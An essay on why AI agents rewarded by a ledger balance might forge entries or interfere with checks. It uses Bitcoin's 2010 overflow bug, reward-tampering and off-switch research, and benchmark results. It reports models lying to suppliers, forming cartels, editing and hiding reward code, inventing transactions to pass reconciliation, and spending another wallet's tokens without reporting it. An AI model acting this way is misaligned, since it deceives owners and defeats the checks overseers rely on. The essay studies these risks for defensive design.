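Bitcoin has no issuer that could do what Paxos did. On August 15, 2010, when the currency was 19 months old, someone exploited a software flaw to create more than 184 billion bitcoin, nearly 9,000 times the intended maximum supply.

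A bitcoin transaction spends coins from earlier transactions and pays them out to new addresses, and it can't pay out more than it spends. The software checked this by adding up the payments, in units of a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin. It stored the total in 64 binary digits, the format whose largest value is 2^63 − 1. This transaction spent half a bitcoin and made two payments of 9,223,372,036,854,277,039 units each, both just below the limit. Their sum was above it, so the total wrapped round to a negative number:

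2 × 9,223,372,036,854,277,039 − 2^64 = −997,538.

The software calculated that the transaction paid out about −0.01 bitcoin, which is less than half a bitcoin, and accepted it. Each of the two addresses then had more than 92 billion bitcoin.

Developer Jeff Garzik pointed out the strange entry on Bitcoin's forum about an hour later. Within a few hours, Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, released a corrected version of the software that rejected such transactions. The correction didn't delete the coins already in Bitcoin's ledger, which is a chain of blocks that each build on the one before. Computers called miners compete to add the next block. Those running the new software rejected the bad block, number 74,638, and started a replacement chain from the block before it.

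For a while there were two chains. Computers running the old software accepted the blocks on both and followed the longer one, which at first contained the 184 billion bitcoin. When the new chain overtook it at block 74,691, these computers switched to the new chain, which removed the false coins without their owners having to do anything.

Whether a replacement chain catches up depends on how much of the miners' computing power supports it. Let *p* be that share and *z* the number of blocks by which the new chain trails. If *p* is more than half, the new chain will almost certainly catch up sooner or later. If it is less than half, the chance is

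(*p* / (1 − *p*))^*z*.

Suppose the new chain is 20 blocks behind. With 45% of the mining power, it has a 1.8% chance of ever catching up. With 60%, it gains two blocks for every ten mined on both chains together, so it catches up after about 100 blocks in total, or 17 hours at Bitcoin's usual rate of one block every ten minutes.

Because of the correction, miners who had extended the bad chain lost the 50 bitcoin they had earned for each of some fifty blocks, and payments on that chain had to be recorded again on the new one. But few people used Bitcoin in 2010, and nobody argued for keeping the extra coins.

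Communities have been much less willing to undo thefts of genuine coins. In May 2019, thieves took about 7,000 bitcoin from Binance. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, considered asking miners to replace the latest blocks but decided against it, partly because doing so would damage Bitcoin's credibility.

Ethereum's users reversed a theft in 2016. An attacker had taken about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's rules kept the ether locked for several weeks, and in that time most of the community agreed to adopt new software that moved it to where investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and continued with the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, in which the attacker kept the coins.

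## When a balance maximiser has reason to prevent discovery and reversal

Bithumb took back 618,212 bitcoin in one evening. The winners who still held the coins couldn't stop it because they had no access to the exchange's ledger or checks. An agent that manages an account for its owner may have more access. If its goal is to maximise the recorded balance, every correction of a false credit lowers the number it is trying to raise, but this gives it a reason to interfere only under certain conditions.

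### From the false entry to the score

A false entry helps the agent only if it is still in the ledger when the owner reads the score, meaning the balance that counts towards the agent's goal. Before then, the agent's action changes the ledger, somebody checks it, and the bank corrects any errors the check finds.

A balance maximiser has reason to interfere with a check on the balance if its owner reads the balance after the check, the agent can affect how the check works, and it plans that far ahead. If the owner reads the balance at 5 p.m., the agent gains nothing by disrupting a reconciliation at midnight. An agent that chooses each action for its effect over the next hour will also ignore the midnight check, even if its owner reads the balance a week later.

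Let *F* be the false amount, *q*₀ its survival probability if the agent leaves the check alone and *q*₁ its survival probability if the agent interferes. Interference is then worth

*F* × (*q*₁ − *q*₀)

before any costs, such as the protective spending considered earlier. Raising the survival probability of a false $1,000,000 from 10% to 60% is worth $500,000, but for a false $10,000 the same interference is worth only $5,000. If there is no false balance, it is worth nothing, because an accurate check would leave the account alone. Preventing false entries therefore also removes the reason to interfere with checks. Protecting the check makes the false entry less attractive in turn, since the million is worth $100,000 to an agent that can't interfere and $600,000 to one that can.

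Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, similarly calculates an agent's expected loss from human intervention as the probability that people intervene multiplied by the resulting loss. Clark adds that this loss can be negative, because even an agent that is certain of its goal may benefit from oversight if it expects people to catch mistakes that would hurt it.

A balance maximiser could have reason to leave a check running even if the check might remove money it had falsely added to its account. Suppose the account holds $10,000,000 of genuine money, and there is a 2% chance that a clerical error will wipe this out before scoring unless the check restores it. The check is worth $200,000 to the agent in expectation. Disabling it to protect a false $100,000 would gain the agent at most $100,000, so the agent would leave it running. The agent would prefer a check that detected only missing money,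 which is a good reason not to let it decide what the check covers.

### Causal influence diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find such incentives from a causal influence diagram. The diagram has a square for the agent's decision, a diamond for each quantity the agent tries to maximise and a circle for each other variable. An arrow pointing to the decision means that the agent knows the variable at the arrow's start when it decides. Any other arrow means that one variable can affect another.

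"Agent Incentives: A Causal Perspective" says that an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if it would matter to the agent to be able to choose its effect on that variable separately from its other effects. The paper proves that a causal diagram allows such an incentive only if its arrows lead from the agent's decision, through the variable, to something the agent maximises.

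Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and tries to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. It might, for instance, show posts that stir up strong emotions because emotional users are easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest instead scoring the system on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The system could then still raise its score by choosing posts the user likes, but not by changing the user's opinions.

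For a false balance, the main path is

action → ledger entry → result of the check → correction → scored balance.

The result of the check is always on this path because the entry affects it. An agent can influence the result by recording a smaller amount, without interfering with anything. To show interference, the diagram needs a separate circle for how the check works, with an arrow to the result. If no path leads from the agent's action to that circle, the agent has no incentive to change how the check works. If there is such a path, the diagram allows an incentive but doesn't prove there is one. It also can't show how strong the incentive would be, which depends on amounts and probabilities like those above.

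### Rocks, diamonds and a goal that can change

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to study agents that can tamper with their own rewards. In its example, an agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the program. Two other squares let the agent change the program by switching the reward for each rock or each diamond between −1 and +1.

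| Agent | How it judges a plan | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | By the rewards it will receive, whatever the program says by then | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current goal and allows for later changes | By today's program, expecting to act differently if the program changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current goal and ignores later changes | By today's program, as if it would always follow it | Doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |
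| Learns the user's goal | By what the user really wants, which it doesn't yet know | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

Judging plans by the current goal removes the reason to switch the rewards to +1. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives a human parallel. Someone considering methamphetamine can predict that addiction would make them stop caring about their health and family. They care about both now, so they refuse, however rewarding the drug would feel.

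But the same reasoning can make an agent resist correction. The second agent in the table avoids the user because it predicts that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. The third doesn't take this into account, so it has no reason to avoid the user. Which kind an owner gets may depend on the training method. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning, which values each action as if the best available actions will follow it, may naturally produce the third kind of agent, while some versions of SARSA, which learns from the actions that actually follow, may produce the second. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, a summary of related work, likewise reports that some standard agents may ignore the possibility that a person might override them.

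Neither kind of agent is safe if its goal is defined by the ledger balance. The third agent would let its owner change its goal from the ledger balance to the amount the bank really owes. But if the bank instead plans to remove a false $1,000,000 from the ledger, the agent's goal stays the same while the balance falls. The agent can predict that change like any other event, and under its current goal, it is a loss of $1,000,000.

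Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that fakes what it sees. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares at a time and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. Hibbard's remedy of judging outcomes by the agent's own model of the world works here, because that model represents the diamonds as fake. As noted earlier, the remedy doesn't stop an agent whose goal is defined in terms of the ledger from forging an entry.

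### Could an agent come to want the number?

An agent might learn to pursue a number even if its designer never chose the ledger as a goal. Cohen and colleagues argue that this could happen to an advanced agent that learns about its goal from rewards. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

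Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may depend on the number on the box, or on whatever number the program receives. If the agent is instead rewarded according to a bank balance, more explanations fit, because the amount the bank owes, the figure in the ledger and the figure that reaches the program normally match.

The agent could find out by making the two numbers differ for a day. Since the program really does pay according to the number it receives, the result would favour the second explanation. Some invented figures show how little suspicion the agent needs before this test is worthwhile. Suppose honest work earns half the maximum reward each day and the agent has *T* days left. On the day of the test, it gets the maximum if the second explanation is right and nothing if it is wrong. If the explanation is right, the agent can collect the maximum on every later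 day too. The test raises its expected reward if it gives the second explanation a probability above

1 / (*T* + 1).

With one day left, the agent would have to think the second explanation more likely than not. With 30 days left, a probability of about 3.2% is enough, and with a year left, about 0.27%.

Cohen and colleagues base their argument on six assumptions. The agent must think of explanations for its surroundings at least as well as a person does, and rationally weigh what it would gain or lose by testing them. It must not start with a strong bias against the explanation that the number itself is the goal, and it must lose little by running the test. They also assume that an agent with enough possible actions can probably do anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat weaker opponents in any game it can win. The last two assumptions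 bear more on whether the agent succeeds than on whether it has a reason to try.

The assumption about bias is open to doubt. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards may find "winning is good" a much simpler explanation than one that involves a computer and its memory. Cohen accepts this for chess but expects it to be less true of agents that work in the real world. An agent that manages bank accounts would have to know about records, programs and the people who read them, so it could easily form the second explanation.

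Another reply is that trained agents may not aim at reward. Clark notes that Alex Turner, an AI researcher known for theorems about power-seeking, has argued that they don't. On this view, reward changes an agent during training, and the agent may come out with a different goal, such as trading well. Cohen answers that an agent that has to master unfamiliar video games within a few dozen attempts must work out what raises its score and then do it. That seems right about unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show that the agent would approach its whole job that way.

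Even if Cohen and colleagues are right, the agent might end up caring about the figure that reaches the reward program and not about the bank's ledger. It would then have reason to interfere with the owner's check on that program, not the bank's check on its ledger. Their argument therefore makes it more plausible that an agent would protect some false record, but it doesn't show which one.

### The off-switch game

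Some agents have a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to benefit a person but is uncertain what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Let *U* be the action's value to the person, where being switched off is worth zero. If the person always decides correctly, they allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of max(*U*, 0), while the better of the other two choices is worth max(average *U*, 0). Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

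Suppose an agent finds an unexpected $1,000,000 credit in its owner's account and wants to do what is best for the owner. The owner gains $1,000,000 by keeping the credit if it is genuine, but keeping it costs them $2,000,000 in legal trouble if it is false. The agent can keep the credit without asking, or ask the owner, who will have it removed if they think it is false.

| How sure the agent is that the credit is genuine | Keep it without asking | Ask an owner who is always right | Ask an owner who is wrong 10% of the time |
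|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $700,000 | $900,000 | $790,000 |
| 99% | $970,000 | $990,000 | $889,000 |
| 100% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 |

The agent should ask an owner who is always right, unless it is certain, in which case asking makes no difference. With the less reliable owner, it should ask only if it is less than about 95% sure.

Now suppose the agent knows that its goal is the ledger balance. It is only 90% sure that the credit is genuine, but the credit adds $1,000,000 to the balance either way. Keeping the credit without asking is worth $1,000,000 if nobody else would remove it, while asking an owner who is always right is worth an expected $900,000. The agent's doubt about the credit gives it no reason to ask, because the owner's answer contains no information about the agent's goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a shutdown that carries no such information to a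 lightning strike.

But a robot that is too unsure of what people want does little useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. Whether a robot should let people switch it off also depends on the mistakes they make. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

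*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds that an agent may have a reason to avoid correction if it knows something the person doesn't. An agent that has seen the invoice behind a credit might have reason not to consult an owner who hasn't. The paper also finds that simple measures to give the person more information can backfire.

An agent's uncertainty about its reward may also not last. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on Ward (2022), *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, asked whether this uncertainty is at best a temporary safeguard, because the agent eventually learns as much as it can about the reward. In the off-switch game, an agent that became certain of what its owner wanted would have no reason to defer to an owner who makes mistakes. That agent would still want to benefit the owner, but one that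 wrongly became certain that the owner wanted a high ledger balance would be much more dangerous.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a reason to comply that doesn't depend on uncertainty. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences will think it worse to ignore a clear request, even if everything that happens afterwards is the same. The paper acknowledges that an agent that cares little for people's preferences would care little about disobeying them. This describes a pure balance maximiser, so a designer would have to make it care somewhat about its owner's requests as well as the balance.

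### Scoring rules and what they leave open

Even if the agent ends up wanting a high balance, the owner can still choose when to read the score and from which record. If a check catches 99% of false entries, disabling it could raise the share that survive from 1% to 100%.

| Where the score comes from | Expected gain from a false $1,000,000 | Further gain from disabling the check |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger, before the check | $1,000,000 | None |
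| The ledger, after a check that the agent can affect | $10,000 | $990,000 |
| The ledger, after a check that the agent can't affect | $10,000 | Not possible |
| An accurate outside record that the agent can't write | None | None |

A short planning horizon has much the same effect as scoring before the check. The agent has reason to make a false entry that counts today but none to interfere with tomorrow's reconciliation. *MONA* (2025) proposes a way to train agents with short horizons while still getting useful long-term work from them. The agent maximises its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It has no incentive to follow a hidden plan over many steps, because later results earn it no extra reward or approval.

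*MONA* accepts that such an agent may still cheat in a single step, but considers this an easier problem. In a bank, that step is making the false entry. An overseer who examines what the agent did can refuse to approve the entry, but one who judges only by the balance might strongly approve of it.

*Asymptotically unambitious artificial general intelligence* proposes combining a short horizon with physical isolation. The agent cares only about rewards within one episode, during which it stays in a sealed room with a human operator, and opening the door ends the episode. Any effect it has on the outside world therefore comes too late to increase its reward. An agent with live access to a bank ledger is not isolated, so its horizon would have to end before it could affect the bank's checks. Many owners would also want an agent that plans for months, because they want their savings to grow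 over that time.

Scoring only reconciled balances, after a delay, cuts the expected gain from the false entry by 99% in the table. But the agent's score now depends on its balance at a later date, so if the agent can affect the check, disabling it becomes worth $990,000. A longer delay gives the bank more chances to find the entry, but also gives the agent more time to interfere. Delayed scoring is therefore useful mainly if somebody else controls the reconciliation. Even then, the owner needs to limit the size of entries, because a small chance of keeping an enormous one is still attractive.

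After the final score, the agent has no reason to protect the false entry, so it wouldn't resist a later audit. But if the owner scores it monthly, the agent has reason to protect the entry between scores, because the same false million would count each time.

The best of these options is to score the agent from a record it can't write to. The score still has to reflect honest work, because an agent that couldn't change its score would have no reason to do anything. It should depend on the real money the agent has earned and on nothing else the agent can affect. For example, an owner might score a trading agent on the assets that an independent custodian reports holding. If the custodian copied its figures from the agent's ledger, a false entry there would still change the score.

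An agent that can't write to a record may still be able to influence someone who can. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They prefer designs that give the agent no reason to tamper. In the fourth design in the rocks-and-diamonds table, the agent's goal is what the user really wants, and everything the user says or does is only evidence about it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the agent can't manipulate what it learns about its goal.

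In the banking version, the agent would try to increase what the bank actually owes the agent's owner and treat the ledger as evidence of that amount, so it would have reason to keep reconciliations accurate. Like any agent whose goal is tied to valid claims, it might still trick somebody into paying. It might also seek evidence in ways people dislike, such as forcefully interrogating its user, an example Everitt and colleagues mention.

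For this design to work, the designer must also tell the agent how far to trust each kind of evidence, including evidence the agent could have altered. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn this from experience, because it never observes the true goal directly. If the designer specified that ledger entries are always correct, the agent could take an entry it had forged as proof that the bank owed the money.

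## What AI agents have done when a balance is the target

The most direct test of the argument would be to reward an AI agent for the balance in a ledger, let it write to that ledger, and see whether it forges an entry. Nobody seems to have published such a test. In the nearest experiments, agents either trade to increase a balance they have no obvious way to edit, or write their own scores that aren't money. The bad behaviour in these experiments falls into three kinds, which have different effects on the ledger.

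| Behaviour | Example | Effect on the ledger | Would cash-out defences help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning by bad conduct | Lying to a supplier to get a lower price | The balance is genuine, though the agent may owe part of it to somebody | No |
| Changing the record | Crediting an account with money that never arrived | The balance is false | No |
| Taking funds in order to spend them | Paying for a task with somebody else's money | Somebody's genuine balance falls | Often |

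Lying to suppliers is weak evidence that an agent wants the number itself, because an agent that wants real wealth might also lie to them. If the argument about cash-out is right, an agent that wants the number itself would change the record.

### Vending-Bench: trading for a year-end balance

In Andon Labs' simulation *Vending-Bench 2*, an AI agent runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. The agent finds suppliers online, orders by email, stocks the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. It is told that it will be judged solely on its "bank account balance" at the end of the year. A can of cola bought for $1.35 and still unsold on the last day therefore lowers the score by $1.35, although a real owner would still have the can.

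The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports scores for several recent models and describes how they behaved. Some of the behaviour below comes from a version of the test in which agents compete at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
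| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion about thirty times |

In all of these cases except GPT-6 Astra's, the model earned money through bad conduct. The models had the same goal but behaved quite differently, so an instruction to maximise a balance doesn't determine how an agent will pursue it. Dishonesty also didn't seem necessary, since the model that never lied made the most.

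Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 per soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had unsuccessfully requested from its current supplier. The new supplier matched the invented price, which would save the agent 35 cents per can.

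The agents also deceived each other. In a competition among Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

Hiding a duplicate shipment comes closest to creating a misleading balance. Suppose a supplier sends 100 extra cans by mistake and the agent sells them for $2.50 each. Customers pay $250 into its account, but if the supplier could demand $1.35 for each can, the agent owes $135 that its balance doesn't show. A score that subtracted debts would remove most of the incentive to hide the shipment, provided someone other than the agent recorded the debts.

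None of the misconduct in the table involves changing the recorded balance. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the tools Andon Labs describes are for searching, sending email, moving stock and taking notes, and none of them lets an agent edit its balance.

In a later result, Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on the benchmark, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), which cites a post by Andon Labs. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, and it suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It was partly right, since the benchmark does include suppliers that cheat or go out of business. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly.

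A model that identifies the money as imaginary has no reason to pursue it as wealth, but it can still pursue a high score. Signs that it is being observed might also change its behaviour. Whether a model behaves well or badly in a simulation, it is therefore hard to infer how it would behave with a real bank account.

The company has since started a test with real money, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents think up businesses and try to make a profit. The 15 businesses it shows had together made 12 sales and lost $2,742, with individual losses from $18 to $503. The agents presumably had not found a way to inflate their published results, which would otherwise look better.

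### MoneyWorld: following a displayed payoff

Vending-Bench gives an already trained model a goal in its instructions. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) instead trained models by reinforcement learning in a synthetic environment called MoneyWorld, and studied the effect of showing a model its own payoff. They report that such a model can become "addicted" to the display. It pursues the displayed payoff in kinds of work it never trained on, gives up the real task to do so, and changes its behaviour when the researchers rewrite the display.

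The detailed figures below are second-hand, from an AI-generated podcast about the paper, *Why Letting an AI Watch Its Own Scoreboard Can Quietly Overwrite Its Safety* (2026).

Each case in MoneyWorld describes a workplace decision and offers a choice of actions. Every action has a money value, which determines the model's reward, and a quality score, which measures how well the action does the real job but never affects training. The action with the highest money value does the job badly.

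In the simpler version of the environment, the wording of the actions reveals which one pays best. Che and Wu trained one group of models with a panel showing the balance, another with the panel hidden, and a third with random figures on it. All three groups learned to take the money, with no measurable difference between them, and average quality fell from about 8.5 to 3. When the researchers changed only the balance line, the models' behaviour did not change.

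The models may still have cared about their balance. An agent that values every dollar equally will prefer an action that adds $14 to one that adds $4 whether it has $100 or $100,000, so rewriting its current balance gives it no reason to choose differently.

The panel mattered once it contained information that the model needed. In the other version, each case secretly rewards one style of work, such as speed or pleasing the customer, and only the panel reveals which. An action in the rewarded style pays about 14, the honest action pays about 4, and guessing blindly among all the styles pays less than 3 on average. Reading the panel can therefore add about 10 to the reward for each case:

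14 − 4 = 10.

In the simpler version the corresponding gain was zero, so training had nothing with which to reinforce the habit of reading the panel.

The results from this version were much more dramatic.

| Panel during training | Panel during the test | What the model chose |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | The style on the panel, in 97–100% of new cases |
| Visible | Rewritten | Whatever style the panel now named |
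| Visible | Hidden | Mostly the honest action, with about 10% money-seeking |
| Hidden or random | Visible or hidden | The honest action |

The models that never had a useful panel stayed honest only because guessing paid less than honest work. If a wrong style paid nothing, following the panel would pay more than honest work whenever the panel was right in more than 4/14 of cases, or about 29%. An ideal maximiser would switch abruptly at that point. Che and Wu's models changed gradually, with money-seeking rising from almost 0% to about 50% and finally 100% as the researchers made the panel more necessary.

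The habit also overrode the models' earlier safety training. Che and Wu trained them on jobs like tutoring, sales and customer support, then tested them on healthcare, hiring and legal work. Before the money training, a model would pass a risky healthcare case to someone for review. Afterwards, with a panel that rewarded clearing the queue, it marked the case as low priority. The trained models chose an unsafe action whenever the panel listed one, but always chose the safe action when the panel was hidden.

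In another test, the safe action paid its usual amount while one unsafe action paid about three times as much. A money-trained model adopted the unsafe action in all three training runs when the panel showed this offer, and in none of them when the panel didn't show it. A model without the money training adopted it in one of three runs, or perhaps two under a longer test.

Three runs are very few, and the most striking percentages depend on an unusual training method. The model received a score for every action on the menu, whereas models normally learn only from the action they take. This let Che and Wu separate dependence on the panel from luck in discovering which action was rewarded. With ordinary rewards, the habit carried over to new kinds of work that didn't involve safety about 77–83% of the time, according to the podcast. Every case was a single multiple-choice decision, and one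 small model showed the effect only after the researchers adjusted its training settings. The contrast between the two versions of MoneyWorld is more convincing than any single percentage.

No action on the menu let a model change its own panel or ledger, and the researchers did all the rewriting. MoneyWorld is therefore a case of earning by bad conduct, and it doesn't establish what goal the models had learned. A model might pursue the payment and use the panel as evidence of what pays, or it might have learned only to do whatever the panel names. In either case, its behaviour would switch when somebody rewrites the panel. Telling the model that the panel is broken might distinguish the two, because a model that pursues the payment should then ignore the panel. To test whether a model pursues the displayed figure itself, researchers could add an action that raises the figure without earning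 anything.

An owner can stop the unsafe choices completely by hiding the panel during risky decisions, but the choices return as soon as the panel is visible again. Hiding it would be difficult with an agent that manages money, because the agent can hardly pay bills without knowing the account balance.

A related experiment suggests that the effects of training on a payoff can spread without a panel. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray, and then behaved more selfishly in other tests, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another. Here too, the behaviour earns more under the rules without altering anyone's records.

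### Models that write their own grades

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* examines something closer to changing the record. It proves that an agent with perfect control of its reward should use that control, and tests whether two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, would learn to do so. Each model had to summarise news articles, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and do single-digit arithmetic.

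The researchers trained the models under three conditions. In the first, the reward was an outside measure of accuracy, and the models did not grade their answers. In the second, each model also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompt, so comparing them shows the effect of rewarding a model according to its own grade.

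When writing summaries, the models rewarded according to the grades they gave themselves soon received nearly the maximum reward, while their accuracy was about 0.05. Llama's accuracy reached about 0.20 when outside scores set its reward. Accuracy measured how closely a summary matched a reference summary, so even a good one could score well below 1.

| Task | Grade sets the reward | Reward ignores the grade |
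|---|---|---|
| Summaries | about 0.92 | about 0.55 |
| Film reviews | about 0.20 | Near zero or negative |

On summaries, separating the grade from the reward removed about 0.37 of the inflation, or two-fifths. The other three-fifths was overconfidence the models showed even when a high grade earned them nothing. On film reviews, where an answer is clearly right or wrong, separation removed nearly all the inflation. An owner who rewards an agent according to its own reports can therefore reduce inflation by using outside evidence instead, but should still not trust the reports.

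Mistral exaggerated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic right, so inflating a grade didn't always replace honest work. This resembles an agent that trades competently and also adds a false credit to its balance, which might be harder to notice than an agent that stops doing the work.

In the ledger analogy, this is like a bank asking each customer to type in their own balance and then paying a bonus based on what they typed. The models had permission to write the record, nobody reversed a false grade, and a high grade was always available. These conditions made changing the record as easy as possible, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model would break a rule or get past a control to do it.

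AI models have edited the code that sets their own reward, though rarely. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) tested this with a model first trained on milder forms of cheating, such as flattering users and altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. When given access to its reward code, the model changed it in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also took steps to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never changed its reward in 100,000 trials.

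The trained model made an attempt in about one in 730 runs. At that rate, a bank that ran such an agent a thousand times a day would see an attempt on most days. However, Anthropic had set up the training to encourage cheating, and the models are now old.

An easy source of reward doesn't always take over an agent's behaviour. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), which gives learning agents an action that tampers with their own reward, discusses an older "noisy TV" experiment. In that experiment, agents were rewarded for curiosity and could change the channel on a television. The television's endless surprises did nothing for the task and slowed learning drastically, but the agents sometimes still learned to pursue the outside reward. The paper also points out that in most such research, exploiting the reward channel is the best strategy by design, and the experiments test whether agents discover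 it.

### Bookkeepers that make the accounts agree

AI bookkeepers have permission to write to a ledger, and some have put false entries in it. In 2025, the New York company Penrose ran a test called AccountingBench to see whether leading models could close the books of a real business, using a year of its financial records. Penrose reported that when unexplained differences piled up, some models invented transactions or brought in unrelated ones so that the accounts would pass the checks. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* cites the test as evidence that language models were not ready for accounting.

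This changes the record, but the target was agreement between two figures. Suppose the ledger shows $100,000 in the bank and the bank statement shows $98,000. The model can make them agree by inventing a $2,000 expense. If the statement instead shows $102,000, the model can invent $2,000 of sales. A balance maximiser would never invent the expense, because it lowers the recorded balance.

Such a bookkeeper could still unintentionally protect a balance maximiser's false entry. The earlier bank, for example, has $50 million in its vault, but its ledger shows $51 million in cash after a false credit.

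| | Cash in the ledger | Cash in the vault | False balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the false credit | $51 million | $50 million | $1 million |
| After the bookkeeper invents a $1 million expense | $50 million | $50 million | $1 million |

The reconciliation now passes even though the false million remains in the account. An auditor could still find it by asking for the bill behind the expense, but the quickest way to find it is gone. An owner might do better to reward a bookkeeper for reporting unexplained differences than for removing them.

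In FinBalance, a more recent benchmark, models turn source documents into journal entries, add these up into a balance sheet and look for contradictions. Leading models did poorly, according to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*. The balance sheet a model reported often differed substantially from the one researchers calculated from its entries.

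A difference like this could come from bad arithmetic or from a figure chosen to look right, and the benchmark's headline results don't show which. It is therefore better classed as a wrong record than as evidence that the agent was trying to produce one. Having ordinary software add up the entries would prevent a total that contradicts them, though the model could still get an entry wrong.

### Test tokens from another wallet

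OpenAI has described an incident on June 26, 2026, in which a research model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family needed test tokens to finish a task, spent some from another wallet, and left this out of its report. Developers use test tokens to try out blockchain software, and the tokens normally have no market value.

Here the agent took funds in order to spend them. A balance maximiser would have had little use for the tokens except to hold them, but in this case the balance fell and the agent got what it wanted from the payment. In that respect it was closer to a human thief, although it wasn't seeking a profit. Defences at the point of spending could have worked, such as requiring a person to approve payments from any wallet the task didn't cover.

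The omission matters for a different reason. An owner who relied on the report would have believed that the agent finished the job with the resources it had. The wallet's transaction record is better evidence because it shows every payment, whether or not the agent mentions it. Reconciling the report with that record works for hidden spending as well as invented income.

### Does a trained model want its reward?

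If none of these agents clearly wanted a number for its own sake, training may not produce agents that do. Alex Turner made the best-known case for this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that people often misunderstand what reward does in training, and so assume that a system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward, as AIXI does by definition.

When an action earns a reward, the training algorithm adjusts the model to make the computations behind that action more likely. The model doesn't have to represent the reward for this to happen. If an agent earns rewards by spotting underpriced shares, training strengthens whatever made it spot them. The trained agent may then pursue underpriced shares without trying to raise the number that the reward program records.

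On this view, an agent can know that tampering would produce an enormous reward and still have no motive to do it. Training could give it that motive only if the agent first tampered, or at least acted on thoughts about reward, and was reinforced for doing so.

That makes exploration important. If an agent forges an entry with probability *ε* in each training episode, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* episodes is

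1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*.

If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance (*ε*) of forging an entry in each episode, the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 episodes is about 1%, so it will probably never receive the reward for forgery. If *ε* is one in a thousand, the chance is above 99.99%. Once the agent has forged an entry and received the reward, further training can make forgery common.

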